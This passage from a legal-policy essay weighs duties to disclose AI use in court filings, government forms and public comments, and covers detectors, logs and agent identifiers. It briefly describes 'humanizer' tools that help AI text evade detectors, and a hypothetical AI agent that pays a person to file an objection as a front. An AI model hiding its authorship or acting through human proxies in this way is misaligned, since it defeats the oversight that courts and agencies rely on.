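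An AI cannot sign as a preparer, because the signer has to be an individual. Whether its provider counts as a preparer depends on the rule. In rulings from 1985, the IRS treated some firms that supplied return-preparation programs as preparers because the programs made substantive tax decisions. A regulation on the privacy of tax information also counts the developers of tax software as preparers. But someone who completes her own return with a commercial program signs it alone and leaves the preparer's section blank. If Lena used a chatbot this way, her return would look self-prepared to the IRS.

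US immigration forms usually have a section for anyone other than the applicant who prepared the form, whether paid or not. The preparer gives a name and contact details and signs a declaration under penalty of perjury. The preparer usually declares that the applicant asked for the help, reviewed the answers and said she understood them, and that the answers reflect only information she provided. Under a federal statute, a person who prepares a false application for a fee and knowingly conceals that role can go to prison for up to five years.

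The immigration declaration comes closest to exposing a relay, because it covers what the applicant understood as well as who wrote the answers. But only someone who dealt with the applicant can truthfully sign it. A chatbot can't swear to anything, and nobody at the company behind it has met her, so an applicant who uses a chatbot herself signs alone. If her cousin types her story into a chatbot and copies the output onto the form, the cousin has to sign as the preparer, and the declaration is false if the chatbot added anything.

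| Form | Who must sign as preparer | Penalty for staying hidden | Can "preparer" cover an AI's provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy petition | Anyone paid to prepare it, except the debtor's lawyer and the lawyer's staff | Up to $500 per failure, tripled for a hidden identity | Yes, if it sells a tool that prepares the forms |
| Tax return | The individual mainly responsible for a return prepared for pay | $50 per failure, adjusted for inflation | For some purposes, but not as a signer |
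| Immigration form | Usually anyone other than the applicant who prepared it | Up to five years in prison if the application is false and the preparer took a fee | Unlikely, because the declaration assumes contact with the applicant |

These rules work best against a person or company that sells its help with a particular form. Someone who relays answers from a free, general-purpose chatbot can truthfully leave all three preparer sections blank.

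### Signing and checking at the patent office

The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) took effect on April 11, 2024, and the office's *Artificial intelligence resources* page still listed it as current in April 2026. The guidance explains how existing rules apply to AI and has no legal force of its own.

Under the guidance, a natural person must personally sign nearly every document. A secretary may not type the signature for her, even on her instructions, and an AI may not insert it either. An AI also can't have an account on the office's filing system or use one as a member of a law firm's support staff. Lena's "approve" button would probably count as a signature in federal court, but it would not satisfy the guidance.

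The signature certifies much the same things as a signature under Rule 11, even when the signer has no lawyer. The signer must have reviewed the document and checked its facts, citations and legal arguments. The office says that "simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry." Patent applicants also file lists of earlier inventions and publications that might affect their claim. If an AI compiles such a list, the signer must review every item, partly to avoid sending the examiner a large number of irrelevant documents.

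Nobody has a general duty to tell the patent office about using AI. The duty arises if the office asks, or if the AI's role is material to whether the invention can be patented. Akopyan explains in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* (2026) that the duty depends on the information the AI gives a person, not on her use of AI. If a chatbot finds an earlier patent on the same device, for example, she may have to disclose that patent but not her use of the chatbot.

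The guidance's main example of material AI use is now out of date. In that example, disclosure is required if someone involved in an application knows that no human contributed significantly to one of the claimed inventions. That test came from separate guidance on inventorship, which the office withdrew on November 28, 2025. Under the replacement, the test is whether a human conceived the invention, and AI is treated as a tool, like laboratory equipment. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026), examiners now question inventorship only if an application lists an AI as an inventor, though courts may still take a stricter view of the resulting patents.

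Evidence that the AI conceived the invention and the named inventor merely passed it on would presumably still be material. Patent law is one of the few areas of American law in which a person's own contribution to the thinking is decisive. But the patent office no longer looks for that evidence, so it depends on the applicant to volunteer facts that could lose her the patent.

The USPTO also disciplines lawyers for unchecked AI work outside its own proceedings. On August 27, 2026, it posted a public reprimand of a California patent attorney, which Nikolaidis (2026), in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*, describes as its first discipline order based on AI use. The attorney, Brian Mitchell, had given a federal court a chart on the meaning of a patent's claims, with AI-invented citations to the patent's own records. Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, adds that he drafted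 the proposed meanings with one AI tool and reviewed them with another. Review by a second AI is therefore a poor substitute for the human check that a signature is supposed to represent.

### The 2017 net neutrality comments

Besides deciding applications, which concern one person's rights, agencies make rules that affect everyone. The Administrative Procedure Act requires a federal agency, before making most new rules, to publish a proposal and invite "interested persons" to send "data, views, or arguments." Data and arguments can be useful no matter who sends them, but views are useful mainly if someone holds them.

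In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites. It received about 22 million comments. In May 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that about 18 million were fake, split roughly equally between the two sides. Richard Pierce, an administrative law specialist, summarizes the findings in a statement published with the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). One college student had filed 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality. Internet providers had paid consultants $8.2 million to generate comments against it.

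The student used software to submit comments under made-up names. Most of the fake comments on the other side carried the names of real people who had not agreed to them. Marketing firms had promised to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, but many invented the responses. None of this required a chatbot. Randolph May, who took part in the proceeding, recalled in another statement that the volume of comments often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made useful comments nearly impossible to find.

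### The campaign against Southern California's air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted seven to five to reject rules meant to cut pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 comments against the proposal, a number its spokesperson called "unusually high" in Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

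A Los Angeles Times investigation, carried by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for using it to oppose the rules. The newspaper could not determine how the campaign had used AI, and CiviClick did not answer its questions.

The district's staff became suspicious of the e-mails' language and metadata and contacted roughly 175 of the apparent senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 e-mails were false. Someone may have used the three names without permission, or those people may have clicked through an online campaign months earlier without reading what it sent for them.

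The district did not conclude that an AI had written the comments. In February 2026 advocates asked the California Attorney General and the Los Angeles District Attorney to investigate. Nobody had then established who paid for the campaign or whose identities it had used without consent, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). The large number of comments and the close vote don't prove that fake comments defeated the rules.

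### The Administrative Conference's position

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted recommendations on such comments in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It separates three problems that often occur together:

- Mass comments arrive in large numbers, often with identical text.
- Computer-generated comments get their substance from software "rather than by humans."
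- Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them.

The Administrative Conference does not recommend banning computer-generated comments or requiring people to disclose them. It advises agencies to flag these comments or store them separately where feasible, to test whether commenters are human, and to say so if they knowingly rely on a computer-generated comment in a final rule. It also recommends letting people whose names appear on comments they never sent have those comments removed or made anonymous.

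It gives several reasons. Computer-generated comments may mislead an agency, which may struggle to tell them from human ones. They also raise the legal question of whether they come from "interested persons," whom the statute invites to comment. They may give the agency less information than human comments would, or different information. False names do the most damage when a commenter claims firsthand knowledge.

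The conference did not decide how much the number of comments should count, and its members disagreed. Pierce argued that it should not count at all, because rulemaking is not a vote and the people who comment are not a representative sample. Nina Mendelson, another senior fellow, agreed that rulemaking is not a vote but thought that ordinary people's views can matter when a rule involves values. She also thought that a large number of comments can alert an agency to resistance it should investigate, and that the writer's identity can matter. For example, a wheelchair user's comment on accessible bathrooms carries information that the same words from someone else would not.

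Pierce is right that a count of comments is poor evidence of public opinion, and AI makes the count even less reliable. An agency can use software to group thousands of identical letters, but an AI can word the same letter differently for every sender. Mendelson's point about identity still holds, because it depends on whether each comment is true of the person who signed it.

### Agreeing, lending a name and losing one

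Suppose a federal housing agency proposes requiring subsidized landlords to repair broken heating within three days. A tenants' group offers an AI tool that writes comments in support, and Lena's name appears on one of them. The comment could have reached the agency in three ways.

If Lena read the comment and agreed with it, it expresses her view even though she wrote none of it. Mendelson made the same argument about form letters, pointing out that companies hire lawyers to write their comments and agencies still treat the views as the companies' own. Under the Administrative Conference's definition, however, the agency should flag Lena's comment as computer-generated if it can. The agency would then be treating her with more suspicion than a landlords' association whose lawyer wrote every word. The comment still has to state the facts of her own situation, so she should have corrected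 anything the AI got wrong about her apartment.

Lena may instead have acted as a relay, typing in her name and tapping "send" without reading the comment. The agency can still weigh the comment's arguments, but it learns little about her views beyond a general sympathy with tenants, and it can't rely on anything the comment says about her apartment. A test for human users would not catch this, because Lena is human, and a call to ask whether she had sent the comment would not catch it either, because she would truthfully say yes. The agency would have to ask her what she thinks of the three-day deadline.

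Or the group may have taken Lena's name from a mailing list without asking. The comment is then no evidence of her views, and submitting it may be a crime. The agency would discover this if it called her or required her to confirm each comment from her own e-mail account. Labeling the comment as AI-written would be accurate in all three cases, so it would not help the agency tell them apart.

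## How a disclosure duty could be drawn, and what it would cost

A disclosure duty could ask for something more useful than an "AI-written" label. Whoever drafts one has to settle:

- the trigger, meaning the fact that makes disclosure necessary;
- who must disclose;
- who receives the disclosure;
- what it must contain;
- when it is due;
- what happens if someone fails to make it.

The duty has to fall on the person who signs or speaks, since a judge can question her but not the AI. Deciding whom she must tell is harder. Court files are usually public, so telling the judge also tells the landlord, and a landlord who knows that an agent reads Lena's e-mail could word his offers to manipulate the agent. She could tell only the judge, but judges are reluctant to receive information that one side can't see, and the landlord still wouldn't know who was making the decisions he was bargaining over.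 He also needs the information earlier than the judge does, before he makes an offer.

Franzella (2025), in *Disclaimer*, suggests that writers deciding what to disclose consider how much of a document AI prepared, which parts, and with which program. One of the sample notices, "AI assisted to develop this material," would be true of all four versions of Lena's answer.

A rule can also give silence a meaning. Davis (2026), a federal magistrate judge in eastern Texas, ordered in April that the court will assume nobody used AI to prepare a filing unless it contains a certificate about AI. A litigant who uses a chatbot and omits the certificate is then, in effect, telling the court that she didn't use AI. If she knew of the order, the ghostwriting judges' charge of deception would fit her well.

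Davis lists penalties up to dismissal of the case, but judges don't always impose such penalties on people without lawyers. In *Allen v. Amazon* (2025), a pro se plaintiff in northern Texas did not make the AI disclosure that a local rule required, and the court declined to impose sanctions.

### Five designs on the same cases

The existing rules and the arguments about them suggest five designs:

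- Certification only: the signer vouches for the paper, and nobody has to mention AI.
- Truthful answers: the signer says nothing about AI unless the judge, agency or other side asks.
- Any-use box: the signer ticks a box if she used AI at all.
- Substantial drafting: she discloses AI only if it wrote a substantial part of the paper.
- AI decisions: she discloses AI only if it decided what to do and she passed the decision on.

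Lena can test each of them at all four grades, from polishing to deciding. Four other filers, also invented, make the test harder.

Samir can't speak, and he types by moving his eyes. He picks a few words, an AI expands them into sentences, and he accepts or rejects each one. A prisoner in much the same position as Jesse Andre has friends outside who ask an AI to write his motions. Ruth is the only officer of a company that AI agents run day to day, and she signs the debt claims and permit applications they prepare. Dan answers an online advertisement that an AI agent placed. The agent pays him $40 to sign an objection to a stranger's building permit and file it with the city.

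The table shows who would have to disclose under the last three designs.

| Filer | Any-use box | Substantial drafting | AI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, polishing | Yes | No | No |
| Lena, drafting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lena, advising | Yes | Yes, if the AI also wrote the answer | No |
| Lena, deciding | Yes | Yes, unless she wrote it herself | Yes |
| Samir | Yes | Probably | No |
| The prisoner | Yes | Yes | Only if the AI, and not his friends, made the decisions |
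| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no person chose to file |
| Dan | Yes, if he knows about the AI | Yes, if he knows | Yes, if he knows |

Certification alone would not require any of them to mention AI. Lena violates it if she files the agent's counterclaim unread, because her certification is then false, but the judge probably won't find out. If she reads the counterclaim and believes it, she has complied. Williams points out that a careful reader can check what a draft contains, but can find out what the AI left out, such as a decisive case or fact, only by redoing the work.

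A duty to answer truthfully adds little to the law, since judges can already punish lies, and it places no burden on people who aren't asked. The difficulty is deciding whom to ask. A judge who questions only people whose papers look too good will burden fluent writers and miss an AI agent that has been told to write plainly. The judge could instead ask everyone without a lawyer, at the first hearing, what they want the court to do and who decided to ask for it.

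The any-use box has the clearest trigger, but it gives the judge the least information because nearly everyone in the table would tick it. It is also unfair to Samir. He has chosen everything he says, but a tick could lead the judge to doubt that, and he could explain it only by describing his disability in a public file. If a court combined the box with Davis's assumption about silence, a person who left the box blank because she didn't realize that her word processor uses AI would be making a false statement.

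A "substantial drafting" rule would spare Lena when a chatbot only corrects her grammar, but people would disagree about what counts. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), 11 participants took part in sessions to design AI disclosure statements for research papers, and several asked for guidance on what to include. One wanted "a clear threshold" and would mention AI only if its part was "substantial." Participants often saw disclosure as an honor system, because nobody could check it. Researchers write for a living, so if they are unsure where the line falls, a tenant probably will be too.

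The rule also fails on the most important point, which is who makes the decisions. It probably covers Samir, even though he decides everything himself, but it misses Lena if her agent tells her to reject the landlord's offer and she writes the letter herself.

A duty to disclose AI decisions separates those two correctly, but its wording causes problems for the other filers. If the prisoner's friends chose the arguments and the AI only wrote them up, he has nothing to disclose, even though he made none of the decisions himself. Dan can't tell whether the stranger who hired him is a person, so he can't tell whether he has an AI's decisions to disclose. Ruth may have set a policy, such as claiming every debt that is 90 days overdue, and left the agents to apply it. Companies have long delegated in this way to clerks and ordinary software, and a separate notice for each claim would repeat the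 same information. One standing statement naming the person who sets the policy and can withdraw a claim would help debtors more. If there is no such person, Ruth should have to say so.

Most of these problems disappear if the form asks about the signer instead of the AI. It could say: "I understand what this paper asks for, and I decided to file it. If I did not, I have named whoever or whatever did." The prisoner would have to name his friends, and Dan would have to say that someone on a website paid him. Lena could sign truthfully if she had weighed advice from her sister or a chatbot and then made up her own mind. Samir could sign too, unless correcting the tool was so slow that he had begun to accept whatever it offered.

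A person who taps "approve" without reading the counterclaim will probably tap the statement without reading it too, or her agent might fill it in for her. A written disclosure works only if the relay is honest and paying attention, so it is best combined with the two spoken questions, which Lena would have to answer herself.

### What people lose by admitting that they used AI

People who comply with a disclosure duty are also likely to lose some trust. The best-known evidence comes from *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, investors, hiring managers and legal analysts. In each experiment, participants trusted a person or firm less after learning that it had used AI.

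The university's summary, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed it, did not prevent the drop. Trust fell further if someone else exposed the AI use.

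Glessmer (2025), a university teacher who summarized the research paper, adds that students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI for grading less than one who said a teaching assistant had helped. People who disclosed AI use could even be trusted less than an AI doing the same job alone.

In a follow-up experiment on why disclosure lowers trust, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann had 94 people imagine working in a warehouse and measured how much they trusted its director after reading his letter dismissing a coworker. Those who learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among the others. The gap is a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect from a small sample. Those who knew about ChatGPT also found the director's way of working less typical, and him less committed and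 less authentic. If the penalty comes partly from AI use seeming unusual, it should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, and it may already have done so.

None of these participants was deciding a lawsuit. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024) reports a test closer to that setting. The researchers gave 33 Czech lawyers and 42 law students two short documents in which a debtor acknowledges a debt. People had written both, but one was labeled AI-generated and the other human-crafted, with the labels swapped for half the group. The documents scored 4.69 out of 5 for correctness under the human label and 4.21 under the AI label. When participants compared the two directly, 35 rated the human-labeled document more correct, 7 chose the AI-labeled one, and 33 rated them equal.

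The label alone caused the difference, and litigants have reason to fear that effect. But the participants were not judges, and the study dates from early 2024, when AI legal writing was much worse. Participants also saw the two labels side by side in bright highlighting, which invited a comparison that a judge reading one brief would not make.

Other research is more favorable to disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study of research abstracts in which a missing disclosure led readers to speculate about who had written the text, while a disclosure settled their suspicions and raised trust. Abstracts written by a person and edited by an AI scored best for clarity. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of 40 news readers, detailed notes about AI use lowered trust but one-line notes did not. A ticked box is nearly useless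 to a court, but requiring a detailed disclosure may therefore reduce trust more.

A loss of trust is sometimes justified. If an agent is making all of Lena's decisions, the landlord has good reason to trust what she says about her intentions less. But the Czech participants marked down documents that deserved the same marks as the others, and a judge who did that to Lena's answer would be treating her unfairly. Disclosure of decisions reduces trust mainly where that is deserved, while the any-use box reduces it for everyone.

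A disclosure duty also disadvantages only the people who obey it, which is why Schilke and Reimann conclude that a mandate needs firm enforcement.

### The objection on behalf of people without lawyers

People who can't afford a lawyer have the most to lose from a badly drawn duty. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92 percent of their civil legal problems, and notes that an AI is often the only help available. That help can be good; Bloomberg Government reports that Vera Scanlon, a chief magistrate judge in New York, has seen "better pleadings" and better-informed responses from pro se litigants, but also invented cases.

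Critics raised this objection to the earliest court orders on AI. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, Daniel Linna of Northwestern University argues that bans take a valuable resource from people who can't pay a lawyer and don't qualify for legal aid. Maura Grossman, a law professor in Toronto, expects lawyers to avoid AI altogether if the requirements become too burdensome. A disclosure duty is milder than a ban, but a tenant may also avoid AI if she fears that the judge will think less of her for using it. She might then file nothing and lose by default.

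The objection is strong against the any-use box and the substantial-drafting rule, which single out the help poor litigants most need. A litigant with money can hire a lawyer to draft for her, and in California neither would have to disclose it. Instead of restrictions, Linna suggests that judges check pro se litigants' citations with the research tools courts already have. That would deal with invented cases without asking anyone about AI, but it would shift the work to the court.

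It is much weaker against a duty that applies only when the signer didn't make the decision. Lena could use a chatbot to explain the law, recommend a defense and write her answer, and still have nothing to report. The duty can also protect people without lawyers. Suppose Lena's landlord were a company like Ruth's, whose agents file an eviction case whenever a tenant falls two months behind. Lena would want to know whether any person had decided to evict her, and whom she could ask to reconsider.

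The duty would still burden some people, because those who hand everything to an agent may be the least able to manage alone. A heavy fine for a missing statement would hurt them most. Judge Wang's approach in Colorado, which lets a filer add a missing certificate and file again, suits this duty better. Judges could reserve penalties for people who answer falsely after being asked in plain words.

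### Why detectors are a poor way to enforce a duty

Schilke and Reimann suggest that a workplace could enforce mandatory disclosure with AI detectors. The NYSBA's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* calls the courts' lack of adequate and reliable detection a risk, especially in small claims courts, where many people represent themselves.

AI-text detectors have become quite accurate on simple cases. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of three detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages that well-known authors had written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly every passage that an AI had written from a basic prompt. But when the AI had imitated a particular author's style from five samples, they missed between 10 and 18 percent.

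No errors in 495 passages is a good result, but it can't rule out a small error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5 percent of human writing would pass such a test without error about one time in twelve. If courts ran that detector on 40,000 human-written complaints, roughly the number of federal pro se cases in a year, it would wrongly flag about 200 of them. A litigant can't easily prove that she didn't use AI, particularly if she wrote on paper or kept no drafts.

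Courts could require a higher score from an AI-text detector before acting on a flag. As BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) explains, a higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text, so a court has to decide which error is worse. Where a flag could end someone's case, the court should treat false accusations as worse.

AI detectors flag human writing more often after an AI has lightly edited it. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI improve the prose of 642 research-paper abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged 64 percent of the improved abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80 percent of those from 2023 to 2025. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 38 and 49 percent, respectively. Neither had flagged any of the older abstracts before the editing.

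The researchers then put the AI's text through a "humanizer," a program that rewrites text to escape detection, and neither detector caught more than 4 percent of the result. The instructions for the light edits allowed more than grammar corrections, and the study tested abstracts, not court papers. Still, the detectors are likely to flag a person who used AI to tidy up her own words and miss one who hid an AI's work, which is the reverse of what a court would want.

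Even a perfect detector would enforce the wrong duty, because it examines wording. It would flag Samir's sentences and pass a letter that Lena wrote on her agent's orders. At most, a flag on one of Lena's letters could be a reason to ask her a question.

### Questions, logs and identifiers

Asking the signer in person takes the fewest resources of any method, and *Andre* shows why the answer should be spoken. According to the District of Connecticut, Andre declared in a written response, which his helper had e-mailed to him, that he made all substantive decisions about his filings himself. He abandoned much of that account only at the hearing. The judge already had the e-mails by then, so the setting doesn't fully explain the change, but a helper can write a declaration more easily than it can answer follow-up questions.

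The *Andre* ruling also mentions a narrower tool. In a 2024 Connecticut case, a judge who could not tell whether a lawyer had secretly written a pro se litigant's papers ordered the litigant to disclose any lawyer's help in future filings. A judge who suspects that Lena is relaying an AI's instructions could order her to state who decided on each new request. Such an order would burden only a person the judge has reason to suspect, and she couldn't claim that she never heard of the rule.

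Questioning a person works badly in disputes that never reach a hearing, and someone who is nervous may answer poorly. A log of the AI's work would be better evidence. Law360 reports that two California federal judges, Araceli Martínez-Olguín and Peter Kang, advised lawyers early on to keep the prompts they used to generate content with AI. Grossman objects that this intrudes on work product and will deter people from using AI.

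A court could answer the question about decisions with a much smaller record. The agent's provider could store when the agent proposed each step, when Lena opened the document, whether she changed it and when she approved it. If she approved a nine-page counterclaim two seconds after it appeared, that would be strong evidence that she hadn't read it. The record would reveal little of her strategy and could clear her of a false accusation. But someone has to keep it, and a person who runs a freely available model on her own computer can delete everything. A court should also hesitate to punish a tenant for failing to save a record she didn't know existed.

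Researchers have also proposed identifiers for AI agents. In the 2025 paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Alan Chan and colleagues describe shared systems that would link an action to the agent that took it and to that agent's user. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, also from 2025, Tobin South and colleagues propose extending existing website login standards so that a person could give an agent a credential showing whom it acts for and what it may do.

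Either system could help if Lena's agent files papers itself. An identifier would show the court that an agent had submitted the counterclaim and that it was acting for her. A delegation credential could also show the limits she had set, for example that the agent may file papers but not reject a settlement. The court's filing system could refuse anything beyond those limits until she confirmed it separately. Neither the identifier nor the credential would prove that she understood what she had delegated.

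If Lena submits the counterclaim through her own login, or reads the agent's reply to the landlord over the phone, the agent's identifier doesn't reach the court or the landlord, who see only a person. Checking that the filer is human doesn't help, because Lena and Dan both pass. Strict identification of agents could increase the use of fronts, since anyone who wanted to hide an agent would have a new reason to pay a person to deliver its decisions.
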